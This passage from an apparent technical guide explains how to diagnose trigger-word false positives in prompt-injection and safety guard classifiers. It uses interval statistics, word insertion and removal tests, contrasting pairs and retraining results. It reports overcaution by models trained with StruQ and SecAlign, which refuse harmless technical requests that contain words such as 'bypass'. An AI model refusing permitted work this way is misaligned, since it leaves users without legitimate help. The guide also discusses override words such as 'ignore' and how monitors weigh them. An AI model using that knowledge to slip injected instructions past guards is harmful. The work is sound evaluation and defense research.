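With counts this small, the percentages need intervals. The Wilson interval works well for small counts. For a share p of n texts, with c = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

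(p + c²/2n ± c√(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n)

Granite's 12 flags give a flag rate, p, of 10.6%, with an interval of 6.2% to 17.6%. For its 2 flags on the one-word texts, the interval is 0.5% to 6.2%. The 8.8-point increase is probably more than chance, but its size is uncertain.

LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 113 three-word texts, which gives an interval of 0% to 3.3%. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 0% to 0%, which is too narrow because 113 texts can't prove that the guard never makes this mistake. The difference between Qwen3Guard's four flags and LLaDA-Guard's zero could easily be chance. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take more than 3,800 texts with no flags.

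Lek and colleagues attribute the increases to the number of trigger words, but the texts also differ in topic. Li and Liu classified 58 of the one-word texts as everyday queries and 16 as technical. Among the three-word texts, 19 were everyday queries and 41 were technical. Granite may therefore be reacting partly to technical subjects. Adding the trigger words one at a time to the same texts would separate their effect from that of the topic.

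LLaDA-Guard's result also doesn't show that it has no trigger words. It mainly detects harmful content, so words associated with prompt injection may not affect it. On PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito", it wrongly flagged about 12%. A guard can also do well on harmless text by rarely flagging anything. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the 339 NotInject texts but detected only 28% of the injection attacks.

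### How much of the effect comes from the words?

Guards designed to detect injected instructions did much worse on NotInject. In 2024, ProtectAIv2 flagged 24% of the texts with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 97% of the texts with one trigger word and all of the others.

Prompt Guard's result on NotInject is weak evidence of trigger words, because the guard also flagged 93% of the ordinary harmless prompts in the WildGuard collection. A guard that flags so many harmless prompts would flag almost everything in NotInject, whatever words it contains. Li and Liu describe 50% accuracy on NotInject as random guessing, but 50% isn't a useful baseline because all the texts are harmless, and a guard that never flagged anything would score 100%. The useful comparison is with the guard's results on the same texts without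 the suspicious words.

The January 2026 paper by Li and colleagues describes the right experiment, which uses three versions of each harmless prompt: the original, one with a trigger word such as "sudo" or "override", and one with a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. If the guard relies on trigger words, only the second version should raise the flag rate.

The paper says that the control words did not raise refusals, but its tables give no rates for them. Its main comparison sets the three-word part of NotInject against several thousand ordinary harmless prompts from other collections. The claim that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50% therefore rests on different texts with three trigger words each. A second test, which removed the trigger words from the NotInject texts, provides better evidence. These are the percentages flagged:

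| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts | Three-word NotInject texts | The same texts without the trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Removing the words lowered ProtectAIv2's flag rate by 30 points, most of the 40-point gap between the first two columns. It lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only 11 points out of a gap of 49, so something else in those texts, perhaps their topics or style, probably explains most of LakeraGuard's flags. Prompt Guard 2, which had the fewest false positives, depended on the words the most. Its flags fell from about 13 to 2 when the words were removed.

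The removal test has no control either. Replacing each trigger word with a neutral one, and deleting three other words from the same texts, would have shown how much of the change came from editing the text rather than from losing the trigger words. The evidence that ProtectAIv2 relies on trigger words is still strong, because the 30-point fall is large and agrees with the 2024 results.

The two papers also show why the version of a guard matters. For ProtectAIv2, whose weights anyone can download, the flag rate on the three-word texts was almost the same in both papers (54.0% and 53.9%). For LakeraGuard, a commercial service, the rate rose from 20.4% in the 2024 paper to 58.5% in the 2026 one, possibly because the service or its settings changed. A trigger confirmed on a hosted guard may therefore need testing again a few months later.

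### Keep the word and change the meaning

An insertion test shows that a word raises the flag rate. It doesn't show whether the classifier also takes the meaning into account. For that, the developer needs contrasting pairs, in which two texts share the suspected word but only one of them is unsafe. Adding versions without the word makes four texts. Suppose a classifier for injected instructions gives them these log-odds:

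| Text | With "ignore" | With a different verb |
|---|---|---|
| A question about a compiler warning | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| A command to drop earlier instructions | 4.0 | 3.5 |

At a threshold of 0, the classifier wrongly flags the question only when it contains "ignore". Replacing "ignore" with the other verb lowers the question's log-odds by 5.0 but the command's by only 0.5. The classifier flags the command with either verb, whereas a pure word list would miss it without "ignore", so the classifier also responds to meaning. One set of four texts is weak evidence because changing the meaning also changes other words, so the developer should average over dozens of sets.

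Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, varied the context instead. They used 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half were about general matters, such as overriding a default timeout, and the others were about security, such as bypassing certificate checks while developing software. They gave the texts to language models trained with StruQ or SecAlign to resist injected instructions, and counted false refusals:

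| Model | General texts | Security texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

The context made almost no difference to the StruQ model. For Llama 3 with SecAlign, the rate rose from 3% (interval 0.6% to 17%) in general texts to 45% (29% to 62%) in security texts, a difference very unlikely to be chance. An insertion test on this model would therefore have identified "bypass" as a trigger if it used only security texts, but not if it used only general ones.

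Li and Zhao conclude that SecAlign models react to the combination of a trigger word and a security context. But all 61 texts contain trigger words, so the security context might be enough by itself. Testing security texts without trigger words would settle this. Li and Zhao selected the texts to expose failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often these models refuse ordinary technical questions. These models also answer requests themselves, and separate guard models may behave differently.

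XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) provides ready-made contrasting texts. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, including questions about killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts. A guard that relies on a word will tend to flag both prompts in a pair, and one that flags neither has missed the unsafe prompt. The number to report is therefore the share of pairs in which the guard flags only the unsafe prompt.

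Lek and colleagues wrote further variants of one XSTest prompt, about a fictional character's credit card details. One variant moved the phrase "credit card details", and another tested whether the fictional owner affected the guards' verdicts. They report that the phrase largely determined the other guards' verdicts and that moving it could reverse them. This result comes from a single prompt, but the method is easy to repeat with any suspected phrase.

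Public test sets also lose their value as fresh text. Li and Liu included a copy of XSTest in their own guard's training data, so its XSTest score would be weak evidence of how it handles new prompts. WildGuard had the highest F1 score on XSTest in Lek and colleagues' comparison (94.55), yet it wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless PHTest prompts. It is safer to use XSTest as a guide for writing new pairs about the subjects the guard's users discuss.

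### An older example: words for social groups

Researchers used similar tests on toxicity classifiers before guard models existed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussion comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. They ran an insertion test on many identity terms by putting each one into the same sentence templates. To reduce the bias, they added harmless text containing those terms to the training data.

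Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, instead penalised BERT classifiers during training for giving group names high importance. They measured importance with a diagnostic method that removes a word and averages the effect over different surrounding words. The resulting classifiers wrongly flagged fewer newspaper articles that mentioned those groups. BERT classifiers are small and old by current standards, so these results don't show how a current guard treats identity terms, but sentence templates are a quick way to check.

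### What to do about a confirmed trigger

The most direct response is to add harmless training texts that contain the word. Li and Liu automated this for their guard, InjecGuard. After training a first version, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless texts containing one, two or three of those tokens, and retrained the guard from scratch with these texts included.

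Scoring tokens alone is a test of sufficiency on very unusual inputs, so it may pick out tokens that cause no trouble in a normal sentence. Li and Liu argue that such mistakes do little harm, because they only add more harmless text to the training data. The number of added texts mattered more:

| Harmless texts added | NotInject texts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 76.0% |
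| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Beyond 500 texts, each reduction in false positives came with more missed attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy. Retraining from scratch also mattered, since the existing guard still flagged 31.9% of NotInject when they fine-tuned it on the new texts instead.

The remedy may work less well in practice than it does on NotInject, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added training texts and the test texts from the same kind of prompt. On difficult harmless texts from another collection, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 91.2%. A developer who tries this should keep some human-written texts for the final test and check how many unsafe texts the new guard misses.

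Changing the threshold is quicker but less precise. In the compiler warning example, raising the threshold from log-odds of 0 to 3 would clear the harmless question and keep both flags on the command. But the new threshold would apply to every text, so the classifier would also stop flagging unsafe texts that score between 0 and 3, whether or not they contain "ignore". The developer needs to count those texts before making the change.

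Human review avoids both problems, but it takes time. A service could send a flagged text to a reviewer whenever replacing the trigger word with a neutral one clears the flag. If the service flags 1,000 texts a day and the replacement clears 200 of them, reviewers have 200 extra texts to read. Their decisions would also provide labelled examples for retraining.

A confirmed trigger doesn't justify dismissing every flag that depends on it. Suppose 100 messages contain "ignore", 90 of them are real attempts to override a model's instructions, and the classifier flags all 100 because of that word. This method is crude, but 90 of the flags are correct, so someone still has to judge each disputed text by its meaning. Other texts containing the word may be flagged because of different triggers, so each flag needs its own deletion test.

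### What a diagnosis should report

Another investigator should be able to repeat the diagnosis from the report. It should include:

- The guard's exact version, policy, settings and threshold, with the date of the runs if it is a hosted service.
- The score used, preferably unrounded log-odds, with the original text's score and the variation between repeated runs.
- The units removed (turns, sentences or words) and the size of the suspected set.
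- The replacement operator, with the actual replacement text. "We neutralised the phrase" is not enough to repeat the edit.
- The controls and their results, including random deletions on the original text and control words on the fresh texts. Flag rates should appear as counts, such as 12 of 113, with an interval.
- The source of the fresh texts, and whether the guard's developers might have trained on them.
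- The total number of runs, including those spent searching, and the number of words or spans tried. A word that was the only suspect is stronger evidence than the best of 60.
- Failed searches, such as single deletions that never cleared the flag, halves that scored as safe or an insertion test that found no difference. A reader who knows that no single word cleared the flag will look for duplicated triggers instead of repeating the same search.
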